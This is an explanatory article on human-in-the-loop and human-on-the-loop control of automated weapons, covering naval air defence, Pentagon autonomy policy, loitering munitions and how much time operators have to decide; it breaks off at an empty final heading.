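# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of weapons when decision time is short

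## How a weapon engagement works and what "the loop" means

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways to keep a person in charge of a weapon that does much of its own searching and aiming. Under human-in-the-loop control, the weapon uses force only after a person approves. Under human-on-the-loop control, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces have had highly automated weapons for decades, mainly to defend ships and bases against missiles, and the same terms now appear in policy on nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. Both kinds of control depend on a person who can understand what is happening and respond in time. Whether a person can do this depends partly on how people and machines divide up an engagement, the sequence from detecting a target to using force against it.

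### The steps of an engagement

The American destroyer USS Carney came home in May 2024 after nearly eight months of shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had launched over the Red Sea. Some were anti-ship ballistic missiles, which climb on a rocket motor and then fall toward the ship at great speed. The captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that each time one appeared, the crew had to determine whether it was coming toward them, whether it was inside the envelope (the region of sky that the ship's weapons could reach), and whether anyone was on deck, where the ship's own launch could hurt them. He said this took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Nieberg, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, 2024).

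The work happens in the combat information center, a dim room full of screens inside the hull. Between 10 and 20 sailors stand watch there under a tactical action officer, according to *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), which draws on interviews with several serving and retired officers.

An engagement starts when a sensor detects something. On a destroyer the sensor is usually a radar, and heat and blown sand in the Red Sea interfere with it. Crews there see long lines on the screen that look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then disappear. The Aegis combat system, which connects the ship's radars to its weapons, filters out some of this clutter, and sailors adjust the settings to local conditions. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that a crew that gets used to discarding clutter "could end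 up dropping a missile", meaning that it could dismiss a real missile as clutter.

Tracking follows. A computer joins successive radar returns into one moving object, gives it a number and works out its course, speed and height.

Then someone has to identify the track. The tactical action officer will "hook and look", which means selecting an unknown object on the display and gathering the ship's evidence about it. The former captain gave the example of a track at 10,000 feet, moving at 340 knots toward the aircraft carrier. He would first think it was a friendly F/A-18 fighter, and the ship's other systems would soon confirm it. But an attack drone may appear on the same bearing and at the same range, only lower, and then the radar or the watchstanders can swap the two tracks, so that each object carries the other's label. Several ships also share one picture over a data link, and one participant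 can force a label onto that picture even when another disagrees. The former captain said identification is hard with a couple of aircraft in the sky and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

Another officer pointed out that a missile from Yemen is easy to recognise by its origin and speed, whereas drones fly like airplanes, and airplanes may belong to either side. Missiles were the fastest threats and left the crew very little time, but they were also the easiest to identify.

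After identification somebody decides whether to shoot. The weapon fires, and the crew or the computer assesses the result, which may mean shooting again.

Machines already do a large part of this. On a modern warship, computers detect and track objects, and people supervise and correct them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, can carry out the whole sequence. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that autonomously performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) adds that the crew keep a manual override. "Evaluation" in the Navy's list replaces two of the crew's steps, identifying and deciding. The gun's computer compares an object's motion with criteria that people chose beforehand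 and treats the object as a target if it meets them, without anyone in the room having to judge what it is.

Crews prefer not to rely on the Phalanx gun because its range is short. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). A retired Navy captain told the paper that this was "obviously not an optimal situation". Lendon wrote in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that the missile was seconds from impact.

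Such engagements have continued. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its 2026 deployment to the Middle East, as Bahtic reported in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (2026). CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the region, reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard launched ballistic missiles toward two American warships in September.

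### Where the loop comes from

The word "loop" comes from feedback control, the branch of engineering concerned with machines that correct themselves. The usual example is a thermostat. A thermometer reads the temperature of a room, a controller compares the reading with the set temperature, and a heater switches on or off. The room warms or cools, which changes the next reading. This closed path from the room to the heater and back is the loop. A person can also do the controller's job. When a helmsman watches a compass and turns the wheel to keep a ship on course, an engineer would say that the system has a human in the loop.

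Pedelty (1965), in *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, a study for NASA, divided control systems into closed loops that run without a person and systems "containing a human in the loop". At first, engineers left the person out only where they thoroughly understood the system and could state simply what good performance was. Other systems needed a person to supply judgment and adapt to events.

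Pedelty also described how the boundary moves. Engineers get a system working with a person in it, study what the person does to control it, and then build machinery that does the same thing. If the machinery is precise and reliable enough, they can remove the person; otherwise, the person stays but has less to do. For example, an aircraft autopilot of the time held the plane steady in roll, pitch and heading, which left the pilot free to navigate and to avoid storms and other aircraft.

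A warship's combat information center still divides the work in much the same way. The computers keep the tracks, and the sailors deal with the contact that could be a drone or a friendly jet. Pedelty saw that designers had trouble getting an exact description of what a pilot was doing, and the same difficulty applies to weapons. An officer who takes a track at 10,000 feet and 340 knots for an F/A-18 is probably drawing on a good deal of experience that nobody has written down, so engineers cannot simply copy it into a set of criteria.

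Supervisory control, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan studied, falls between the helmsman's manual steering and the thermostat's automatic control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. The name likens the operator to a supervisor who directs and monitors a subordinate. The person gives the vehicle's computer a task, the computer runs the motors using its own sensors, and the person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. This creates two circuits, a fast one through the machine alone and a slower one through the person. The arrangement works well as long as problems develop slowly enough for the person to catch them.

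Sheridan and others found the same kind of job in chemical plants, nuclear power stations, aircraft and ships. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) wrote in *Supervisory Control Systems* that doing this job well requires a person to absorb a lot of information quickly and draw fairly complex inferences from it, and that the decisions can have very serious consequences. A tactical action officer on watch faces much the same demands and stakes.

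Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept the loop metaphor for a remotely controlled robot, where information flows in from the sensors and instructions flow back to the motors. They object to using it for decision systems in general, because most have no such return path. They also distinguish a control loop, in which a person gives instructions that change what happens next, from an information loop, in which a colleague keeps someone informed and normally expects no action. The objection about the return path has less force for a gun like the Phalanx, which fires, checks the target again and fires again if necessary. The distinction between control and information applies fully to weapons, since an operator may see every track on the screen and still have no practical way to affect the shot.

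### Boyd and the contest over time

Most soldiers who hear "the loop" will think of a different one, the OODA loop. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and later an Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. Boyd was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on the blog Slightly East of New, he did not need a sketch of the loop until the early 1990s.

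The idea grew out of air combat, where Boyd wanted a fighter that could change its manoeuvres faster than an opponent could follow. He generalised from this in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, his collected briefing slides. To win, he argued, one side should work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle, so that the situation has already changed by the time the adversary understands it. On one slide, he advised compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's.

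A thermostat only needs to be quick enough for the room, but in Boyd's account the opponent has a loop too, so no fixed speed is ever sufficient. Any step that takes time is a possible weakness, including a person's approval of a shot. Engineers used the phrase before Boyd did, as DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop*, but many writers now treat the two uses as the same. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American aerospace defence, who told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop in order to decide "at the speed of relevance". That reason is much closer to Boyd's idea than to control engineering, where the terms come from.

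Boyd's own ideas support simple haste less than this usage implies. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest in which the side that cycles faster loses because it has misread the situation and acts quickly in the wrong direction. On this reading, orientation is by far the most important part of the cycle. For an air-defence crew, orientation would be identification, the step that the officers in the Red Sea found so difficult.

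### Which human

People who argue about "the human" in the loop often mean different people. The operator is the person at the console during the engagement, such as the tactical action officer or the sailor at the air-warfare screen. The commander authorises the mission and decides which weapons to switch on, in which mode and where. The designer, who may be a team of engineers and officials, sets the rules the machine uses to distinguish targets from other objects.

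On the Carney, the captain was a commander in this sense. Because the ballistic missiles came so fast, Robertson said, he had to have complete confidence in his tactical action officers, their watch teams and the ship's systems. This suggests that much of his control came from training and instructing the crew beforehand. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, gives the starker hypothetical example of a commander who turns on a sentry gun that then fires at anything moving within an area. The commander can also turn the gun off, but the entry concludes that this ability is not enough to count as human supervision, since the gun selects and engages its targets by itself once it is on.

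The designer's part is easy to overlook because the designer is absent when things go wrong. DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy's investigation blamed mistakes by the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made such mistakes more likely. The jurist James Baker, whom DiNapoli also cites, goes further, arguing that a human is always in the loop in some manner because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine.

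Baker's point is true, but it would make every weapon a human-in-the-loop weapon, so the phrase would no longer distinguish some weapons from others. Whether a human is in the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. DiNapoli gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes all of driving, but is only supervising if it includes just speed and distance.

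For fast weapons, how much time "the human" has depends on which human is meant. A designer may have years to think about a targeting rule and a commander may have hours or days before a mission, while an operator has the seconds between detection and impact. The claim that people control such a weapon is therefore much easier to defend if "people" means designers and commanders. Much of the dispute is about whether their control can make up for an operator having almost no time.

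### Seconds in air defence, minutes in nuclear command

Nuclear command raises the same question, but the decision takes place over minutes. Satellites and radars detect what may be a missile launch, computers track it, and officers must judge whether the attack is real before a national leader decides how to respond. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, barred US agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Officers and leaders have more time than the crew of the Carney had, but they may have to interpret much stranger evidence, and they cannot fire, assess the result and correct a mistake with another shot.

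In both settings, oversight depends on a person having time to understand what the machine is reporting and act on it, and faster weapons take away that time.

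## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

How much a shortage of time matters depends on what the weapon does while a person is still deciding. The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" should make this clear, but writers use them loosely. Many of these writers are discussing the policy of the US Defense Department, which sorts weapons into categories that only partly match these terms.

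### Two sets of definitions

*Losing Humanity*, a report that the campaign group Human Rights Watch published in November 2012, gives a standard set of three definitions, all quoted by DiNapoli. Human-in-the-loop weapons are robots that choose targets and use force "only with a human command". Human-on-the-loop weapons choose targets and use force by themselves, while an operator watches and can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do so without any human input or interaction.

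A remotely piloted drone is in the loop because its operator decides whether to fire, sometimes after watching a house for hours. The Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that destroys incoming Russian drones, does not need approval for each interception, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline*. It is on the loop if its crew can call it off. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the Russian V2U of 2025 as an example of a weapon out of the loop. The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved.

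The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The department calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

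The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons deliberately omits the word "loop". Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which he distinguishes from requiring a human in the loop. Many people have still read the phrase into the policy. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) took the original directive to require, as a basic rule, that a human be "in the loop" for lethal force. Pentagon officials have said the same many times at public events, according to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024). The phrase did appear in US policy on nuclear weapons, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

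The two vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| Loop term | If the person does nothing | Can the person prevent the shot? | Closest Pentagon category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The weapon does not fire | Yes, by withholding approval | Semi-autonomous |
| Human on the loop | The weapon fires | Yes, by intervening in time | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Human out of the loop | The weapon fires | No | Autonomous, with no operator supervision |

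The 2012 Human Rights Watch definitions only loosely match the Pentagon's. They put supervised and unsupervised weapons in separate groups, whereas the Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. An official who calls a ship's gun autonomous may therefore mean a gun with a sailor beside it ready to shut it off. Human Rights Watch has since moved toward the Pentagon's grouping. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human inputs, which covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

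The person's task also differs. In *Losing Humanity* the person commands the use of force, but under the directive the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon only has to select the target. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if someone picks the target and it then waits several minutes for a good moment to fire, even though nobody gives a command at the time of the shot.

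The Pentagon's version of supervision is weaker than "on the loop" suggests. Humans must be able to end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, which allows some damage. A crew that shuts down a malfunctioning gun after one wrong shot may have met the definition without preventing that shot. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, is more sceptical and thinks that being on the loop will almost certainly not enable anyone to pause, question and stop a machine that is already running.

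### When the person does nothing

Most of this confusion clears up if one asks what happens to a particular shot when the person does nothing. Human-in-the-loop control follows a consent rule, under which the weapon does not fire, while human-on-the-loop control follows a veto rule, under which it does.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied supervisory control, put the two rules at adjacent levels of a ten-level scale of automation. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, reproduces the scale from a 1983 paper. It starts with a computer that offers no help and ends with one that decides everything and reports nothing. At level five, the computer carries out its proposed action if the person approves. At level six, it acts automatically unless the person vetoes the action in the time allowed. The computer may do the same analysis and choose the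 same action at both levels, in which case the only difference is that at level six it acts if the person doesn't reply. From level seven upward, the person learns of the action afterward, if at all.

Researchers on civilian automation make the same distinction. Wilson and colleagues distinguish machines that act unless a person stops them from machines that act only when a person tells them to. They cite a 1991 work by Billings on aircraft automation, which used "management by consent" for an arrangement that required the pilot's involvement and so kept the pilot at least partly aware of what the aircraft was doing.

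The operator may do nothing because they are unsure, looking at another screen, or dead. Their input may also fail to arrive because the console has frozen or an enemy is jamming the radio. In all these cases the weapon receives no input, so the rule determines the outcome.

Suppose a destroyer's computer wrongly labels a returning F/A-18 as an attack drone while the officer responsible is busy with something else. Under a consent rule the jet lands safely, and under a veto rule the ship shoots it down. If the object really is a drone, it hits the ship under the consent rule, and the ship destroys it under the veto rule. Choosing between the rules therefore means choosing which mistake a distracted or overloaded crew will make. The Cipher Brief defends the veto rule for saturation attacks by drones, arguing that waiting for a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths, including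 civilian deaths. That argument is strongest where nearly everything in the sky is hostile, and weaker over the Red Sea, where friendly jets and attack drones can look alike on a screen. How well people can use either rule also depends on how much time they have.

Some definitions of on-the-loop weapons do not specify what the weapon does if its operator fails to respond. Saxon, following an earlier legal writer, describes them as weapons whose human monitors can "either confirm or veto the machine's decisions". This definition covers both weapons that follow a consent rule, which would not act without the operator's confirmation, and weapons that would act unless the operator vetoed the decision.

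Official language has the same gap. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026, quotes the doctrine as describing present systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". The doctrine describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This wording doesn't specify what happens after the AI initiates an action. "Human monitoring" could mean that the software proposes a strike and waits for approval, which would still be human-in-the-loop control, or that it launches the strike while a person watches, with or without a means of stopping it.

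### Weapons that search after launch

The definitions are harder to apply when a weapon keeps looking for its target after launch. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991, is a mild example. According to Providence, the pilot finds an aircraft on the jet's radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it.

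The launch follows a consent rule, since the missile stays on the wing if the pilot does nothing. The missile could still find an aircraft the pilot did not choose, and the Department of Defense deals with this through a condition about tactics. It counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on procedures that make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, only the selected targets will be in its "acquisition basket", roughly the region in which it can detect something. The category therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile, and the same missile fired into a sky full of other aircraft would fit the definition poorly.

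Horowitz describes a hypothetical later missile, used where jamming has cut off communication. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and the missile searches for a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz considers the human decisions the same as with an AMRAAM, with the more advanced seeker as the only difference.

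That is convincing if the operator had a particular aircraft in mind and the missile could hardly find any other. It is less convincing if the operator knew only that enemy aircraft of some type were probably in the area, because then the missile selects the target. The directive's glossary supports this distinction. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of aircraft does not.

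Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that patrols a wide area, detects enemy radars by their emissions and dives on one. According to Saxon, the last human decision is to launch it, and nobody assesses the individual target. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, has given conflicting accounts. The company told Saxon by email in 2015 that there is always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets and that current systems have no loitering mode, but its promotional material described a weapon that "loiters for many hours, detecting and attacking emitting targets".

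If the promotional material is accurate, the Harpy is an out-of-the-loop weapon by the 2012 definition, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It has existed since the early 1990s. The Harpy also shows that requiring human consent at launch does not by itself put a person in the loop for the choice of target. The AMRAAM pilot approves an attack on one aircraft that the pilot has already found, whereas the Harpy crew approve an attack on whichever radar turns out to be transmitting. The crew may not learn which radar it was until the munition has hit it.

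Just Security describes a harder case that falls between these two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The original order seems to satisfy the directive, which gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one at a time, even within the area the brigade assigned. According to Just Security, doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the first target was responsible.

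If the drones could pick out the very tanks that the reconnaissance aircraft saw, the brigade's approval would arguably still cover them. If they can recognise only that something is a tank, they are attacking a type of target within an area, much as the Harpy does. A tank from another unit, or one whose crew is trying to surrender, would look the same to them. When it is unclear whether the approval still applies, a strict consent rule requires the drones to report that the formation has gone and hold off until someone approves a new target. This takes time and needs a working radio link, and commanders often send a swarm because they expect to have neither.

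### The objection that the loop can go anywhere

Critics of the loop vocabulary would take these cases as proof that it does not work. Their main complaint is that a person's place depends on where one draws the loop. Providence illustrates this with the AMRAAM. The pilot is out of the loop if it covers only the missile's choice of course, but in it if it includes the decision to release the missile. Joseph Chapa had made a similar argument in a September 2024 essay, *Please Stop Saying "Human-In-The-Loop"*. DiNapoli reports that Chapa argued one could describe an imaginary swarm of autonomous drones as in, on or out of the loop.

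The loop can also be defined so broadly that it always includes a human, as it is in James Baker's argument. The legal scholars Schmitt and Thurnher, whom Saxon quotes, also conclude that a human is always in the loop, because humans decide to deploy a weapon and set its parameters. Saxon answers that soldiers and commanders are in effect out of the loop when a weapon uses force too fast for anyone to intervene. Both views are right, because Schmitt and Thurnher are describing the deployment of a weapon and Saxon is describing a single use of force.

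DiNapoli's example of adaptive cruise control, in which the driver is in the loop of driving the car but on the loop of keeping its distance, shows how to avoid this problem. We can consider each decision separately without settling the driver's overall place. The first such system, which Mitsubishi introduced in 1992, only warned of objects ahead, so the car did not slow down if the driver did nothing. Later systems brake by themselves, so the car slows unless the driver overrides them. The decision to switch on the cruise control has always been under a consent rule, because it stays off until the driver acts. People can agree on what happens in each case if the driver does nothing, even if they disagree about how large "the loop" is.

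The method also works for weapons if one names the decision, the person and the last moment when that person could affect the decision. The US Air Force is developing unmanned "loyal wingman" aircraft to fly with crewed fighters, and Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, compared the pilot's role to calling plays in football. DiNapoli asks whether calling a play puts the pilot in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would say no, because he regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

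What happens if the pilot does nothing can differ between stages of an attack. If the wingmen attack nothing until the pilot calls a play, the attack cannot start without the pilot's consent. After that, each missile might need further approval, launch unless the pilot objects, or launch whatever the pilot does. An engineer could find out which from the design and the orders. The question would have to be answered separately for a wingman that broke off to deal with a sudden threat to the pilot's aircraft.

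This reply preserves the distinction between the two rules, but it doesn't establish which decision matters most, and people with something to sell or defend may pick a flattering one. Wilson and colleagues call the result "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Such language makes a system look good by mentioning a human and leaving out what the human does. In response to the Bloomberg report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The value of that assurance depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical, and the official did not list them.

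DiNapoli also objects that the vocabulary sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement. An operator who approves everything still satisfies a consent rule. The approval may also rest on a computer's judgments. Colonel Denny Traas, a Dutch air force officer whom Saxon interviewed, described how the F-35 fighter differs from the older F-16. The F-16 pilot combines reports from several sensors and judges whether an approaching aircraft is friendly. The F-35's computers combine the data and present the result. "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know," Traas said, adding that at least the pilot no longer had to spend time weighing several sources. The F-35 pilot still has to fire the weapon, so the consent rule holds, but the computer now does much of the identification on which the consent depends.

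Software can also draw up the list of targets beforehand. *Defining Autonomy*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote after the White House ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 in June 2026, argues that the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. A missile that flies to coordinates from a human operator looks semi-autonomous on its own. If a program chose the coordinates and the operator passed them on, the choice of target needs to be examined separately, including whether a target stays on the list when nobody reviews it.

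Some critics would drop terms based on the loop. Providence argues that describing people by their position relative to a machine's loop gives the machine's task priority, and that designers should define the human's task first and then ask where a machine can help. Horowitz wants officials to speak of human judgment and responsibility, because "loop" implies continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided weapons lack.

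Horowitz is right about ordinary weapons, but his preferred terms are less exact than the ones he wants to replace. By his account, human judgment is behind a missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft, an automatic gun that a sailor has switched on, and a missile that nobody can recall. These weapons do different things when the operator does nothing. "Human judgment" may well be the better phrase for assigning blame afterward, but the consent and veto rules are better for predicting what a weapon will do.

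### Changing category by a switch, an order or a lost signal

The type of control over a given weapon can also change from one minute to the next. Horowitz writes that a person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly, but that the operator can turn on an automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can track and engage. Turning it on is under a consent rule, since the gun stays in its normal mode unless somebody touches the switch. Every shot after that is under a veto rule until somebody turns the automatic mode off, so a sailor who looks away for five seconds allows whatever the gun fires at in that time. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system also has an automatic mode. Akerson, a legal writer whom Saxon cites, calls the ability to switch between on-the-loop and in-the-loop control "variable autonomy".

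An order can have the same effect without changing the machine. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Just Security reports that the company has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", meaning the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort once the drone has found a potential target.

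Anduril has marketed the Altius as operating under a veto rule, but users reportedly operate it under a consent rule. If much of that restriction lies in operating procedure, as Just Security's account suggests, a commander or a change in software settings could lift it. The directive accounts for this problem: when the department decides whether a weapon needs extra approval from senior officials, it treats one with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous.

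A weapon may also change category when its radio link fails, without anyone on its own side choosing the change. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition could keep pursuing a selected target after losing contact, though operators flew them until the final dive. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, could also adjust their course after losing the signal, though operators chose the final targets on their screens.

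The effect of a lost link depends on when it fails and which rule the drone follows. If the operator has already approved the target, the drone continues under that approval, and the operator loses only the chance to call it off, for example because a civilian has walked into view. If the link fails before anyone has approved a target, a drone under a consent rule must not attack. A drone under a veto rule, however, continues to select and attack targets with no human involved, because the operator's objection can no longer reach it.

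The best-known dispute over whether a weapon was fully autonomous concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya's civil war, without a data connection between the operator and the drone. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes this and says that an operator is meant to carry out every part of a precision strike. The answer depends on whether a person had chosen the targets before the connection was lost. The missing connection alone is not enough to decide it, since a Switchblade drone may also have none in its final dive.

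## How much time a person has to intervene

The decision window runs from the moment a person can first know of a target to the last moment when approving or stopping the shot still has an effect. For a ship under missile attack, a few distances and speeds are enough to estimate the window.

### Working out the decision window

The estimate starts with the time the missile takes to travel from where the ship's radar detects it to the last point where intercepting it is still useful. That point is some distance from the ship, because debris from a missile destroyed too close can still hit the hull. The total time is the distance between the two points divided by the missile's speed.

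The crew can't use all of it. The computer needs several radar returns before it has a reliable track, and the interceptor needs time to fly out, so it has to leave before the missile reaches the intercept point. The rest is the decision window:

decision window = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

The curve of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect a missile flying just above the sea, however powerful the radar is. A common rule of thumb gives the radar horizon in kilometres as 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. A radar 20 m above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at a height of 5 m when it is up to about 27.6 km away.

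The heights in this example and the figures that follow are illustrative assumptions. Suppose the last useful intercept point is 2 km from the ship, tracking takes 10 seconds and the interceptor flies for 3.3 seconds, at an average of about 600 m/s. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 85 seconds to cover the 25.6 km, which leaves a window of about 72 seconds. A missile at 900 m/s leaves about 15 seconds. Tripling the speed removes almost four-fifths of the window because tracking and the interceptor's flight still take the same time.

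The crew have these two windows only if they fire at the last useful moment, which leaves no second chance if they miss. If they want time for another shot, and need 3 seconds to see that the first has failed, the first interceptor must meet the missile farther out, which also lengthens its flight. This cuts the window to about 63 seconds against the slower missile and to zero against the faster one, where the ship gets two shots only if it fires the first as soon as it has a track.

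The time available also depends on whether the crew or the machine controls when the weapon fires. Under a consent rule, the crew can take the whole 15 seconds if they accept having only one shot. Under a veto rule, the machine may fire as soon as it has a track, so the person has only the delay that the designers or the crew built in. If there is no delay, nobody can prevent the first shot.

### What a person can do in that time

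People can respond to a simple signal in a fraction of a second. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the 19th century Francis Galton measured reaction times below 190 milliseconds in young people responding to visual signals. Recent large studies have found slower times, partly because computer equipment adds delays. But these tests only require people to respond to a signal they are waiting for, while an operator has to notice an alert, identify the object, decide what to do and then act.

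Researchers have studied a similar task in cars that drive themselves until they need help. In an analysis of 520 cases reported in the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

Drivers who take over from an automated system don't necessarily understand the traffic around them. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is around them and what it is about to do. A driver may therefore steer for several seconds before knowing what is in the next lane. Likewise, a weapon operator could press "approve" within 3 seconds and satisfy a rule requiring human consent without knowing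 what the target was.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It estimates that people need roughly 3 seconds for even minimal awareness, and that extra time brings worthwhile gains up to about 7 seconds. For these figures it cites a laboratory study of automated driving, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), and a Canadian defence report on telling friend from foe.

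Figures from driving probably understate the time an air-defence officer needs. Drivers look at a road, which they have years of practice reading, while the officer looks at symbols and may have to check them against radio calls and other ships' reports. But an officer who has followed a track for several minutes starts with a much better grasp of the situation than a driver who was playing with a phone. ARI itself treats 5 seconds as the lower limit of what is possible. Its proposal would let commanders waive the minimum and would exempt time-critical defences, presumably including the ship in the example. It would mainly affect weapons used to attack, where a 5-second pause usually does less harm.

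By these standards, 72 seconds is enough time for a crew to question an identification, call another ship and look again. Fifteen seconds allows one look and one decision, and crews have worked with about that much. The captain of the Carney said the whole response to a ballistic missile took nine to 20 seconds, and Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy commander cited by Forces News, estimated that crews in the Red Sea might have less than 20 seconds to decide.

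### Many targets at once

In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. If eight missiles cross the horizon together and one officer reviews them in turn, the 72-second window leaves about 9 seconds for each. That is enough for a trained officer to make a basic check if nothing is confusing. The 15-second window leaves 1.9 seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but not to check the missile. At ARI's 5 seconds per missile, the officer would get through three of the eight in that window.

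The time a person has to intervene depends less on how many weapons arrive than on how close together they come. Nieberg reports that in December 2023 the destroyer USS Laboon and carrier jets shot down 12 drones, three ballistic missiles and two cruise missiles in ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. If the same 17 weapons had arrived within a minute, there would have been no time to decide on each one.

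Crews can save time by making one decision for a group of targets. An officer who sees eight objects approaching on the same bearing at 900 m/s can reasonably approve firing at all of them, since friendly aircraft are unlikely to fly that way. This works much less well with slow drones, which may share the sky with returning jets and helicopters. More operators would also help, though they would have to agree on who handles which track and avoid firing twice at the same one.

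Software can overload people on the attacking side too. Ukraine's Avengers platform searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, while people validate the targets and allocate the munitions. At that rate, a new target appears every 50 seconds, and five analysts on duty at all times would have about four minutes for each. The article raises the reasonable concern that exhausted staff will approve whatever the software suggests. An army can reduce this pressure by hiring more analysts or leaving a target until the next day, options that a ship with eight missiles approaching doesn't have.

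### How the two rules handle late answers

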